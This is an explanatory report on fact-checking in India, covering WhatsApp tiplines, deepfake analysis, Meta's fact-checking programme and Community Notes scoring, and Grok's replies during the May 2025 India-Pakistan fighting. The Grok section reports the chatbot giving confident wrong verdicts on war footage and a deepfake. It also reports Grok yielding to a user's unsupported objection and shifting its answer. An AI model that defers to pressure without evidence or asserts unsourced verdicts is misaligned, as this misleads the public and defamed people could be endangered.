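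A journalist can skim ten results, but an automatic reply needs the first one to be right, which is much harder to achieve. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou et al., 2025) tested two embedding models on similar data. The better one ranked a correct fact-check first for only 38.8% of posts, although it had one among the top 20 for 88.5%. Its first result nearly always had a similarity between 0.8 and 1.0, so a high score was weak evidence of a correct match. A fragment of web page code, included in the collection by mistake, ranked first for 12 different posts.

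Asking a language model whether each result was relevant helped, but the gain depended heavily on the model. The share of posts with a correct first result rose to 63.1% with Qwen3 8B and was 42.8% with Gemma 3 12B, but there was almost no gain with Llama 3.1 8B. True accuracy is probably somewhat higher throughout, since Peng and colleagues note that the dataset omits many valid matches and that roughly 15% of its links depend on images, which a text model cannot process. Even so, a tipline that sent the first result to everyone would send many irrelevant fact-checks. Vykopal and colleagues did not test code-mixed posts, which could well be harder.

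Training on fact-checks makes embeddings better suited to this task. In an example from *Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026), a general model split one claim into three groups, partly because some versions mentioned a "heart attack" and others "heart poison". Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga trained the model further on 28,000 pairs of matching claims, so that matching claims would have more similar embeddings and unrelated claims less similar ones. The average similarity of matching pairs rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, but that of non-matching pairs fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The wider gap makes it easier to set a threshold for a match. However, the matching pairs were labelled by language models and had been used in training, so the benefit on a newsroom's own messages will probably be smaller.

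Some of the main tests of fact-checking software still leave out Indian languages. The multilingual tasks in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a yearly competition, cover Arabic, English, German, French and Spanish. An Indian newsroom could build its own test set from its fact-checkers' decisions, because each suggested match they confirm or reject becomes a labelled example in the language and spelling its readers use.

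### Newsrooms and the 2024 election

Balkrishna, who leads fact-checking at the India Today Group, said in a 2021 interview with Meedan, which makes Check, that the tool's automation filtered out spam and let the team handle a volume of WhatsApp messages that would be difficult to manage by hand. The team still wanted the tool to be faster. The interview gives no figures for how much time it saved.

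Claim matching can only reuse existing fact-checks. Fact Crescendo, which also runs a WhatsApp line, publishes in nine regional languages. Its co-founder Rahul Namboori wrote for Poynter (2022) that its regional teams pick up local claims that the national media may not cover. Without such teams, a tipline in Assamese or Odia would have little to send users except fact-checks translated from other languages.

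For the 2024 general election, more than 50 newsrooms and fact-checking organisations, including BOOM, The Quint, Factly and the news agency Press Trust of India, pooled their work in the Shakti collective. More than 260 fact-checkers, reporters and editors collaborated daily for three months, according to GIJN's *Lessons Learned from the Fact-Checking Collective That Covered India’s National Elections*. The fact-checkers looked for false claims early, and publishers spread the fact-checks, especially in regional languages. This is a sensible way to reach the separate audiences that Shahi and Hale found, since one newsroom's fact-check could reach the readers of many others.

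Syed Nazakat, who wrote the article, heads DataLEADS, the company that led the collective. Nazakat says the collective protected millions of voters but gives no count of fact-checks or readers, and no evidence that anyone changed their mind. The article's description of the election misinformation is more useful. Most of it was in images and videos, and claims about rigged voting machines increased in regional languages. False claims targeted all parties, including the ruling one.

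### The claim of "35 times more effective"

Jain and Bandhakavi (2021) make a much bolder claim for automation in the 2019 election. *Misinformation and the Indian Election* states that semi-automated fact-checks proved "35 times more effective than traditional fact-checks" against fake news on WhatsApp. Lyric Jain founded Logically, which sold fact-checking technology, and the chapter's stated purpose is to showcase its authors' own tools.

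The abstract compares semi-automated with traditional fact-checks but does not define "effective" or explain how it was measured on an encrypted service. The surrounding argument is about speed, and speed alone could produce such a number. If a rumour's audience doubled every hour, a fact-check published just over five hours earlier would appear when 35 times fewer people had seen the rumour. The fact-check could still be wrong, miss the people who saw the rumour or fail to persuade them. Without the measure and the data, the figure is a company's claim about its own product, and a newsroom should not base a budget on it.

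### Suspected deepfakes

Claim matching is of little use for a new recording of a politician's voice. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a partner in Shakti, launched the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in March 2024 with support from Meta. People forward suspicious audio and video to its WhatsApp tipline, which opened in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Analysts look for the original footage and for signs of manipulation, such as lip movements that don't match the words. They also run clips through several detectors, including commercial ones from Hive and Hiya, and consult outside forensic specialists on difficult cases.

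One reason to use several methods is that a clip may be mostly genuine. Suppose a 60-second clip of a speech includes six seconds of cloned voice, and a detector scores each second from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake). If it gives the genuine seconds 0.05 and the cloned ones 0.95, the average is only 0.14, and the clip passes. The detector could instead flag any clip with at least one high-scoring second, but this would cause more false alarms. If it wrongly gave a high score to 1% of genuine seconds, independently of each other, it would flag about 45% of genuine one-minute clips. An analyst therefore needs to see which seconds scored high and listen to them.

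WhatsApp's video compression makes deepfakes harder to detect because it removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. Background music and crowd noise can similarly hide a cloned voice. A detector trained mainly on English speech may also be less reliable in Tamil or Bhojpuri, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in any one Indian language.

Even a correct deepfake detection result may not show whether a clip is misleading. If a party uses a cloned voice to dub a leader's real speech into Tamil, labelling the audio synthetic is correct, but the leader did say those things in another language.

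Nazakat reports that the 2024 election brought fewer deepfakes than fact-checkers had expected, though some used cloned celebrity voices to influence young and first-time voters. Fact-checkers' workload has probably grown since, given the rise in AI-made content among BOOM's fact-checks.

### Privacy and funding

A tipline leaves WhatsApp's encryption intact, because a user chooses to forward each message. As with donated messages, the other people in the chat have not agreed to the forwarding, and a forwarded message may contain their names or phone numbers. The tipline also needs the user's number to reply, and a record of which rumours a person asked about could reveal their politics. Shahi and Hale received only anonymous identifiers.

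The 2022 study of the Checkpoint tipline suggests a more private way to detect known falsehoods. A phone could download a list of short codes for images and texts that fact-checkers had debunked, then check incoming messages against the list on the device. The researchers estimate that this could identify up to 40% of shares of potential misinformation in public groups, if fact-checkers responded quickly and chose the right items. Users could choose whose list to trust, as they do with antivirus software, which matters because whoever controls the list decides which political messages carry a warning.

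Tiplines are also open to manipulation. A party could ask thousands of supporters to forward a rival's claims, which would make those claims look more popular and push them up the queue. The researchers recommend limiting the number of requests per user, but this does little when each supporter sends only one message.

Much of the money and technical support has come from technology companies. WhatsApp supported Checkpoint and later worked with Facebook and Meedan on permanent tiplines, while Google supported Shakti. Meta also pays some of the same newsrooms to check posts on its other platforms. If that support ended, a tipline might still appear to work, because its software could keep sending old fact-checks after the journalists who updated them had left.

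## Meta's paid fact-checkers and Community Notes in India

Meta pays fact-checkers to rate public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes. Under that system, users write corrections, and the platform shows only those rated helpful by people who usually disagree. The Indian fact-checking programme continued into 2026 on a smaller budget. For now, Community Notes would be a poor replacement for it in India, mainly because X, whose algorithm Meta adopted, has published very few notes in Indian languages.

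### How one rating reaches many posts

Meta's software fills a queue with posts that may be false, using signals such as reports from users and comments that express disbelief. Fact-checkers choose posts from the queue or find their own. They prioritize claims that are "timely, trending and consequential", according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), an opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The Board found earlier that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of posts in the queue.

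After researching a claim, the fact-checker publishes an article and gives the post a rating. According to Meta's *Expanding Our Third-Party Fact Checking Program in India* (2022), Meta shows posts rated "false", "altered" or "partly false" to fewer people, adds a warning label that links to the article, and notifies anyone who has shared the post or tries to. It may also stop recommending the post and refuse to run it as an advertisement. Outsiders can only estimate how much reach a post loses, because they don't know who would otherwise have seen it.

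Meta hired fact-checkers certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, as The India Forum's *With Meta Pulling the Plug, are Indian Fact-Checkers at Risk?* reports. In July 2022 it had 11 partners in India, covering 15 languages. Press Trust of India later became the twelfth, and no other country had as many partners, according to Storyboard18's *Meta boosts India fact-checking programme with PTI partnership*.

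Even 12 partners can check only a tiny fraction of posts themselves. At The Quint, six or seven fact-checkers publish about 90 stories a month, according to CJR's *India’s Fact-Checkers React to Meta’s Policy Change* (2025). At that pace, all 12 partners together would publish about 35 stories a day, many on the same rumours. The programme therefore relies on software that finds copies of a rated post and gives them the same label, using matching methods similar to those of the tiplines.

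A copied label is correct only if both posts make the same claim. Alt News' *Fact-checking political speech* (2020) describes a video of a mock funeral for Prime Minister Modi, filmed in Tamil Nadu in 2017. In 2018 people shared it as a procession in Pakistan, and in 2020 as a protest by Indian farmers. Software that matched only the video would label both false versions, but it would also label a post that gave the true place and year. Software that also required a matching caption could miss a false post if someone translated the caption.

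Alt News also found that many copies of fact-checked posts had no label. In one case, people shared a video of a woman wrecking her husband's milk shop after learning that he was married to someone else, and falsely claimed that he was a Muslim who had trapped a Hindu woman. Facebook put a warning on a post that BOOM linked to in its fact-check, but not on other posts with the same video and claim. Alt News asked Facebook whether it relied on fact-checkers to flag each copy and got no answer. These examples are old, and Alt News picked them by hand, so they cannot show what share of copies Meta misses today.

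### The exemption for politicians

In November 2020 Himanta Biswa Sarma, a BJP politician who became chief minister of Assam the following year, shared a video of a crowd cheering the leader of a rival party at an airport. Sarma claimed the crowd had chanted "Pakistan zindabad" ("long live Pakistan"). Alt News, BOOM and The Quint all found the claim false, and Facebook labelled the post "false information". Facebook then removed the label, saying it was a mistake because politicians' posts are not eligible for fact-checking.

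Facebook's definition of a politician included candidates, office-holders, many of their appointees, and parties and their leaders. The exemption was still in force in March 2026, when the Oversight Board published its opinion. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended it by arguing that people should be able to see what politicians say, and that the media already scrutinise political speech more than any other kind. The first argument is a good reason not to reduce a post's reach, but it doesn't rule out a label, which leaves the post visible. Alt News disputes the claim about scrutiny, at least for India. Modi had held no press conferences in six years, and several news organisations repeated Sarma's claim before fact-checkers examined it.

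The exemption favours whoever holds office. If a parent posts the message about free school lunches, a fact-checker can rate it false and Meta will reduce its reach. If the chief minister has stopped the lunches but denies it on Facebook, a fact-checker can publish an article about the denial but cannot attach it to the post. Opposition politicians are also exempt, but those with the most followers benefit most. Ordinary users who upload a politician's false video are not exempt, though Alt News found three copies of Sarma's video without a warning.

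Facebook was also inconsistent. Posts by Udit Raj of Congress and Tajinder Bagga of the BJP kept their labels, although both men seem to fit the definition of a politician. Because they belong to different parties, careless enforcement is a more likely explanation than favouritism, but three cases are too few to be sure.

Community Notes have no such exemption, so they could in principle cover the posts that fact-checkers cannot rate. *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System*, which India's Trusted Information Alliance submitted to the Oversight Board in December 2025, gives an example from X. After an explosion in Delhi that November, the head of the Aam Aadmi Party's Delhi unit posted two photographs of a patient in hospital, one with the city's chief minister and one with Modi a day later. The caption pointed out the patient's new clothes and new plaster, implying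 that the injuries were fake. Fact-checkers explained the change by establishing when each visit took place. They could not have rated the post on Facebook, because a politician wrote it. Any contributor on X could have proposed a note, but no note had appeared when the alliance made its submission.

### Lower fees and no announced end date

When Meta announced the American change in January 2025, it told its Indian partners that their contracts for that year would stand, but the Hindustan Times reported that Meta could end them with one month's notice. In February 2026, The Hindu's *Meta to cut pay outs to fact-checking partners in India* cited two people familiar with the discussions, who said that Meta had cut fees by a third to a half for the next six months. Meta did not comment. The Oversight Board cites media reports that Meta renewed contracts outside the United States for 2026 with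 less funding.

If The Quint's output fell in proportion to such a cut, it would drop from 90 stories a month to between 45 and 60. Other journalists' work there could also be affected, because the grants have helped pay for it. Small organisations that only fact-check are at greater risk, and one of The Hindu's sources thought some might have to lay off staff.

Meta does not appear to have announced what it would pay after those six months or, as of December 2026, to have set a date for replacing the Indian programme. Its plans for Latin America are clearer. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in September and hopes they will end the need for paid fact-checking there, but it gave no timetable.

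The Oversight Board's criteria would make India a difficult place to introduce notes. The Board advised Meta to leave out, at least initially, countries with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access, such as government shutdowns. It also advised Meta to delay notes where it cannot support a country's languages, and before major elections if its safeguards are inadequate. India has well-organised party IT cells, frequent regional internet shutdowns and seven state elections in 2027. In *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta accepts the advice in part and mentions possible delays around elections, but names no country.

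### How the scoring works

On Meta's platforms, a contributor must be over 18, with an account more than six months old and no serious violations. Contributors write notes, each with a link to a source, and rate other people's notes as helpful or not. Meta built its scoring system from X's public code, which predicts each rating as

*m* + *a* + *b* + *xy*.

Here *m* is the same for every rating. The rater's term *a* is high for people who rate most notes as helpful, and the note's term *b* is high for notes that people generally like. The numbers *x* and *y* represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

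The program receives only the ratings, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. It searches for the values of all these terms that bring its predictions closest to the ratings, with a penalty for large values. It then publishes a note if *b* reaches a threshold, which is 0.40 in X's standard settings. Meta has not disclosed its threshold.

Suppose a note under the lunch message says, correctly, that the scheme is continuing. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *m* be 0.2 and every rater's *a* be 0, and ignore the penalty. The chief minister's supporters have viewpoint +1 and all rate the note helpful. Opponents have viewpoint −1 and all rate it unhelpful. The best fit then satisfies

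0.2 + *b* + *y* = 1 and 0.2 + *b* − *y* = 0,

which gives *b* = 0.3 and *y* = 0.5. The note is accurate, but *b* is below 0.40, so X would not show it. The result would be the same if 90 of 100 raters were supporters, even though 90% of the ratings would then be "helpful". If 80% of the opponents also rated the note helpful, the right-hand side of the second equation would become 0.8. That would raise *b* to 0.7, and the note would appear.

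This prevents a party from publishing notes just by recruiting more raters than its rivals. It also lets one side block an accurate note by not rating it helpful. In research cited by the Oversight Board, 74% of misleading posts on X that had an accurate note proposed never displayed it. Another study found that roughly half of notes concerned "soft news", such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on political events often went unpublished. Some of this loss is deliberate, because a high threshold also filters out bad notes.

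### One axis for many divisions

Because each viewpoint is a single number, the program can represent only one main division among raters. It has no information about anyone's party, religion, caste or region, and finds the division that best explains the ratings. One expert told the Board that this division could even be a disagreement about a football star.

The limitation is dangerous when rival groups share a prejudice. Suppose 45 raters support one party (*x* = +1), 45 support its rival (*x* = −1), and 10 belong to a religious minority that sides with neither (*x* = 0). Both parties' supporters like a note that smears the minority, but the 10 minority raters reject it. With the same *m* and *a* as before, the best fit is *y* = 0 and *b* = 0.7, so the note is shown under the post and appears to have the endorsement of people who usually disagree.

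The program could prevent this by also placing the minority at −1 and everyone else at +1 on a second axis. It could then attribute the ratings to that division, and the note's own term would fall to 0.3, below the threshold. Experts told the Board there is no technical obstacle to using several axes. However, each new axis would add another division for notes to bridge, so fewer would qualify. The program would also need many ratings from each group to find the axes.

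The Oversight Board cites a group of South Asian organisations that presented some evidence of such majoritarian effects on X's notes in India. The Board considers the evidence too limited to show how common the problem is, but plausible enough that Meta should investigate. Other experts defended the single axis, arguing that the algorithm was meant only to find limited areas of agreement.

Language makes the problem harder in India. Someone who reads only Tamil cannot rate a Hindi note, so Tamil and Hindi raters have few notes in common. The main political division in Tamil Nadu, between two regional parties and their allies, also differs from the one in Uttar Pradesh. A single model would have to place raters from both states on one scale, relying mostly on ratings from the few people who rate notes in both languages or in English.

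### Notes in Indian languages

The Trusted Information Alliance counted the Community Notes posted on X in ten Indian languages from the system's launch to early December 2025. The alliance includes fact-checkers and argues for keeping Meta's paid fact-checking programme, but it based its figures on X's public data.

| Language | Contributors | Notes written | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
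| Hindi | 389 | 1,264 | 40 |
| Urdu | 204 | 544 | 9 |
| Tamil | 100 | 224 | 4 |
| Malayalam | 26 | 83 | 0 |
| Marathi | 45 | 70 | 0 |
| Telugu | 18 | 21 | 1 |
| Kannada | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Bengali | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Gujarati | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Punjabi | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 805 | 2,241 | 55 |

The ten languages together account for about 0.09% of more than 2.5 million notes worldwide. (The submission's text has 0.894%, but its table has the correct figure, 0.0894%.) The 55 helpful notes are fewer than the fact-checks The Quint's team publishes in a month. The count leaves out English notes on Indian posts, and there may be more of those. The Urdu and Bengali totals may also include notes from Pakistan and Bangladesh.

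Raters had marked only 17 of the 2,241 notes as unhelpful, while 1,928 still needed more ratings. Research quoted in the submission found that 2.3% of notes in South Asian languages appeared, compared with 8.25% of notes worldwide, and that those in South Asian languages typically needed more than 80 ratings to appear. Meta might do better, since Facebook and Instagram have far more Indian users than X. But when the Oversight Board published its opinion, Meta's notes worked in only six languages, of which only English was widely used in India.

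X now allows AI programs to write notes, to increase the number of notes. A program could quickly turn an English fact-check into Hindi and Tamil notes, but most notes in Indian languages are already waiting for ratings, and more drafts would lengthen the queue. The Board also fears that someone could tune a program to favour one side while sounding neutral, and that notes written by similar models would crowd out minority views. Meta told the Board that it does not plan to accept notes submitted by AI, but its contributors may use AI to help them write, so some of its notes will still be partly machine-written.

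A small pool of raters is also easier to manipulate. The Board cites research finding that if 5% to 20% of raters act in bad faith, they can block helpful notes they target. For a note with 80 ratings, that is between 4 and 16 people, which any party's IT cell could supply. Meta says it monitors for such behaviour and has found none, but the Board had no data to check this. Contributors can also vote against one of Meta's notes for two weeks after it appears, and may get it removed.

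### Arguments for and against the change

Zuckerberg said in 2025 that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created". Meta also objects to the penalties in the old programme. A note adds information without reducing a post's reach or its author's income, so a mistaken note does less damage than a mistaken rating. Notes can also cover opinions and politicians' posts. Some research cited by the Board found that people trust notes more than fact-checkers' warnings, although other studies found notes less accurate than professional fact-checks.

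The charge of political bias takes a different form in India. Alt News reported in 2020 that most of Facebook's Indian partners, except BOOM and The Quint, did little to check misinformation led by the BJP. This complaint is about which claims fact-checkers choose to check, and Community Notes would not remove that problem. Studies found that American contributors on X tend to write notes on posts from the other political side. If Indian contributors do the same, supporters of the party with the more active base will propose more notes, even if many never appear.

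Indian fact-checkers doubt that a crowd would have handled the most dangerous rumours. After a deadly train crash in 2023, posts falsely blamed a Muslim station master. The Quint checked the claim with people who had been at the scene and with the authorities, and Facebook soon attached warnings to the posts. A former deputy editor of The Quint argues in CJR that Community Notes would never have achieved this. That can't be proved, but a note writer without access to witnesses would have had to wait for a journalist's report to cite.

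Fact-checkers in India are not clearly faster than Community Notes. Studies cited by the Board found that notes on X take an average of 26 or 65.7 hours to appear, while the Trusted Information Alliance cites an average of 14 days. Indian tiplines take almost three days on average, which is within that range, although a fact-checker's rating also reduces the reach of copies that appear later.

Coverage is a bigger difference. The publication Indicator found that 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the American bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025 had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its system is newer than X's and that notes now appear on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checkers' labels used to. Both can be true if contributors mostly annotate posts that fact-checkers would have ignored, but in that case the notes don't replace the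 fact-checks. Outlook India's *X’s Community Notes Failed To Flag 93% Of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of false claims about the American midterm elections on X. These results come mostly from English posts in a country with many contributors, so coverage in Hindi or Telugu would probably be lower.

Notes also depend on the work of fact-checkers. Fact-checking organisations are the third most cited kind of source in X's notes. A study quoted by the Trusted Information Alliance found that notes citing them were more likely to appear (12%, against 8.3% overall) and appeared 90 minutes sooner. If Meta's cuts force a Telugu or Assamese newsroom to close, note writers in that language will have fewer articles to link to. European fact-checkers have proposed that Meta give certified organisations priority, for example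 by publishing their notes automatically or giving their ratings more weight. This would be especially useful in languages with too few raters, but Meta would again be relying on professional fact-checkers, whom Zuckerberg called biased.

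## Grok as a fact-checker in the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025

Anyone on X who tags Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, under a post gets a public reply within minutes, while a Community Note often takes a day or more to appear. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, many of Grok's answers were accurate, but it also mistook videos from Sudan, Chile and the United States for Indian attacks on Pakistan. Studies of more ordinary posts put Grok close to professional fact-checkers, but the studies' accuracy figures come from English-language requests and are a poor guide to its accuracy on war footage.

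### Four days of fighting

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India announced Operation Sindoor, with strikes on nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Both sides then used missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May, according to *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Pakistani digital rights group. Pakistan reported about 30 deaths and India reported 16 in the Jammu region, but these figures remain contested.

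False claims spread immediately. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, had examined about 70 different false posts by the end of 7 May, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*. Television channels added to them. The Hindi channel Times Now Navbharat falsely announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) reports that another Hindi channel, Aaj Tak, presented 2023 footage of Israeli airstrikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur.

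The most successful rumour was that India had destroyed the port of Karachi. One X post that declared the port "in ashes" got 2 million views. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) found that at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack based on such posts. On 9 May the port's X account announced heavy damage, but the port blamed hackers for the post.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 posts on X and found Community Notes on only 73 of them. Many users asked "@grok is this true?" instead.

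### What people asked and what Grok answered

On 11 May an Indian air marshal listed the Pakistani airbases that India had hit, including Nur Khan, near Islamabad. X users soon shared a video of wrecked aircraft as proof of the damage there. Grok identified it as a missile strike on Nur Khan, according to an AFP story in Dawn. But the video showed only passenger planes, one with the word "Sudan" on its tail. Alt News ran a reverse image search and found the same video in an Instagram post from 31 March about Khartoum's airport, which had become a battlefield in Sudan's civil war. Grok probably went wrong because the caption matched the day's news. It apparently did not look for earlier copies, although one had been online for six weeks.

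Grok gave two different wrong answers about footage of an early 2025 plane crash in Philadelphia, which users had shared as the burning port of Karachi. In a reply that Alt News reproduces, Grok identified it as the probable result of Indian strikes on Bahawalpur and Muridke, which are hundreds of kilometres inland. The reply mentioned a "DUNKIN" sign, the name of an American doughnut chain, but treated it as possibly a stray frame. *When AI gets it wrong* (Dheeshma, 2025) describes another reply, in which Grok concluded that the Indian navy had probably struck Karachi. That reply cited Indian media reports and statements from the port, which may have included the hacked post, and barely mentioned Pakistani denials. One copy of the footage had a Community Note within 40 minutes, so the correct origin was not hard to find.

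In a third case, a Hindi post on 7 May shared a clip of a falling plane and claimed that the Indian army had shot down a Pakistani "F17". Grok replied in English that India TV and Oneindia had reported the loss of a JF-17, and that the clip probably showed it, although Pakistan had not confirmed this. Alt News found that the clip was unrelated to the conflict and might come from a video game. Grok seems to have understood the Hindi, since it gave the plane's correct name, but it wrongly treated reports of a crash as evidence about the clip.

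The next day, a deepfake video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman confirming the loss of two jets. Grok replied that the video matched reports from outlets such as the Indian channel NDTV and that there was "no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated". Hany Farid, a forensic expert cited in *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted* (Chowdhury, 2025), confirmed that it was a deepfake. Agreement with news reports is weak evidence that a video is authentic, since a forger can make it match what the media have already reported.

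Correcting Grok did not always help. Kangana Ranaut, an actor and BJP member of parliament, shared a video that Grok identified as airstrikes on Bahawalpur, partly because the ground looked sandy. A user objected, without offering evidence, that the operation had involved no ground-to-ground fire. Grok accepted this and replied that the video probably showed the aftermath of an airstrike, but it actually showed a 2015 machine-gun event in Kentucky. In July 2025, by contrast, an Alt News journalist responded to Grok's mistaken answer about a car attack by citing a police statement, and Grok corrected the location.

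Some mistakes concerned Indian politics and could have put people in danger. Grok accepted as genuine two altered photographs of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi with a YouTuber whom police had arrested on accusations of spying for Pakistan. In another picture, it misidentified the journalist Rana Ayyub as the same YouTuber.

Chowdhury acknowledges that many of Grok's answers on the conflict were accurate but does not say how many. Fact-checkers tend to collect mistakes because correct answers are rarely newsworthy, so these cases show the kinds of errors Grok makes but cannot be used to estimate its error rate.

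### Why breaking news is hard

Reliable evidence may not exist early in a conflict. India did not confirm that it had lost fighter jets until almost a month after the fighting began. In May, a fact-checker that called reports of the losses false because India hadn't confirmed them would have been wrong, and one that confidently called them true would have been relying on Pakistani claims. India had also ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts, which left Indian users with fewer sources from the other side. On one disputed claim, ISD notes, Grok replied that the two sides' conflicting accounts made the situation complex, which is less satisfying than a verdict but more accurate.

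Early posts also become sources for news reports, which a chatbot may then count as independent evidence. Suppose a chatbot finds ten news reports of a strike on Karachi, each from an outlet with a 30% chance of wrongly reporting such a strike. The chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰) if the outlets work independently, but 30% if they all copied the same post. A system that counts reports without tracing their origins cannot distinguish these cases. It will also tend to favour the country with more online media in the language of the search, which Dheeshma suspects happened with the Indian reports on Karachi.

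Pictures need separate evidence of where and when they were taken. Suppose 20 videos circulate as footage of one strike, and five are genuine. If both governments then confirm the strike, a video picked at random still has a 25% chance of being genuine. The chance may fall, because an official announcement sends people looking for dramatic pictures to go with it, as probably happened with Nur Khan.

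The same problem appeared a month later in the war between Israel and Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv. Grok relied on accurate reports of Iranian attacks, from outlets such as CNN and CBS News, and called the video real.

DFRLab also compared 312 of Grok's answers about one AI-generated video of a ruined airport. In 31% of its answers before a Community Note appeared, Grok wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. It sometimes gave contradictory answers within the same minute. Someone could easily exploit this variation by asking repeatedly and sharing only a screenshot that confirms the claim. If the answers were independent, asking five times would give an 84% chance of at least one confirmation (1 − 0.69⁵).

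Indian users were already sharing screenshots of Grok's replies before the conflict. In March 2025 a television editor who had compared schools in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu answered her critics with a screenshot of a Grok reply that supported her. The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* reports that another chatbot, Perplexity, also endorsed the comparison at first but gave a different answer when a user reworded the question.

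### Results from larger samples

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) provides the largest count of fact-checking requests. Its first version found 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. A revised version from September 2026, cited in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), puts the number at 1,555,275.

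People who asked Grok were more often Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis for Indian parties. If BJP supporters and their opponents also preferred different chatbots, they would sometimes receive opposite verdicts. In the first version of the study, one chatbot rated a post true and the other rated it false in 13.6% of cases where both gave a rating.

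To test accuracy, the researchers had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts for the revised version. Grok-3, the model available during the May conflict, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, that gap is well within sampling error, so Grok-3 agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with one another. But the low agreement among the professionals limits the test, because no verdict can match all of them where they disagree, which makes it hard to distinguish a good chatbot from a mediocre one.

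The result also depends on the sample. In the first version of the study, which used 100 posts, Grok's replies on X agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly did better than the replies on X.

To study what people doubt, Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies to posts that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 queries, or 29,294 posts after they removed deleted posts and replies within conversations. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these posts, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". The share was 50.8% for posts about war and geopolitics.

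These are Grok's own verdicts, so they do not establish that half the posts were accurate. Wack and Warren checked a sample with Perplexity, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding cases it could not resolve. However, the two chatbots can make the same mistakes because they search the same web.

If the even split is roughly right, it exposes a weakness in other kinds of fact-checking. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish a verdict of "true", and X's rules do not let it display a Community Note that confirms a post, so a user who doubts a genuine video of a bombed building would get no help from a note. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a visible note. Half of these notes were written more than 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok and became visible later still, whereas Grok's typical reply took 59 seconds.

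Grok answers quickly but gives readers little evidence they can check. Only 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it answered about, though it gave a mixed answer on 20%. A human fact-checker would probably decline far more often in the first hours of a war.

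Only about 5% of the answered queries in the sample concerned whether an image or video was authentic, although such material caused the worst mistakes in May 2025. This is partly because the search phrases included "is this true" and "is this correct" but not "is this real", a natural question to ask about a video. Grok could therefore be fairly accurate on the sample as a whole and still do badly on war footage.

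### Evidence from India and newer versions

Neither study reports an accuracy figure for India specifically. The users presumably include Indians who write in English, but neither study separates them from Americans. The samples leave out most people who asked in Hindi, Tamil or Hinglish, and many posts about local events that only the regional press covers. Grok's lower accuracy on Hindi news questions suggests that its answers to these users would be worse.

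The study by Bobek and colleagues comes closest to covering the conflict. It uses a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from 7 March to 28 May 2025, in which 6.3% of the prompts (about 10,700) were in Hindi. That would be enough for fact-checkers to rate a few hundred answers about the fighting, but the study did not assess accuracy. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of Grok's replies to Indian-language posts on X.

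Grok's replies in the study had a median of 44 views, compared with 2.9 million for one post with the Philadelphia footage. Most of Grok's mistakes therefore misled few people directly. However, the count excludes views of screenshots, and people are more likely to share a screenshot of a reply that supports one side.

Newer versions of Grok have also misidentified war footage. On 28 February 2026, during American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) documents three answers Grok gave about one video of the aftermath. Grok first placed the video in Peshawar in 2014, then in Kabul in 2021, and finally, correctly, in Minab. An investigative reporter had confirmed the location by matching the building to satellite images. This was the reverse of the Khartoum mistake, because Grok dismissed real evidence of an attack as old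 footage. In one reply, Grok also denied that anyone had struck an Iranian school.

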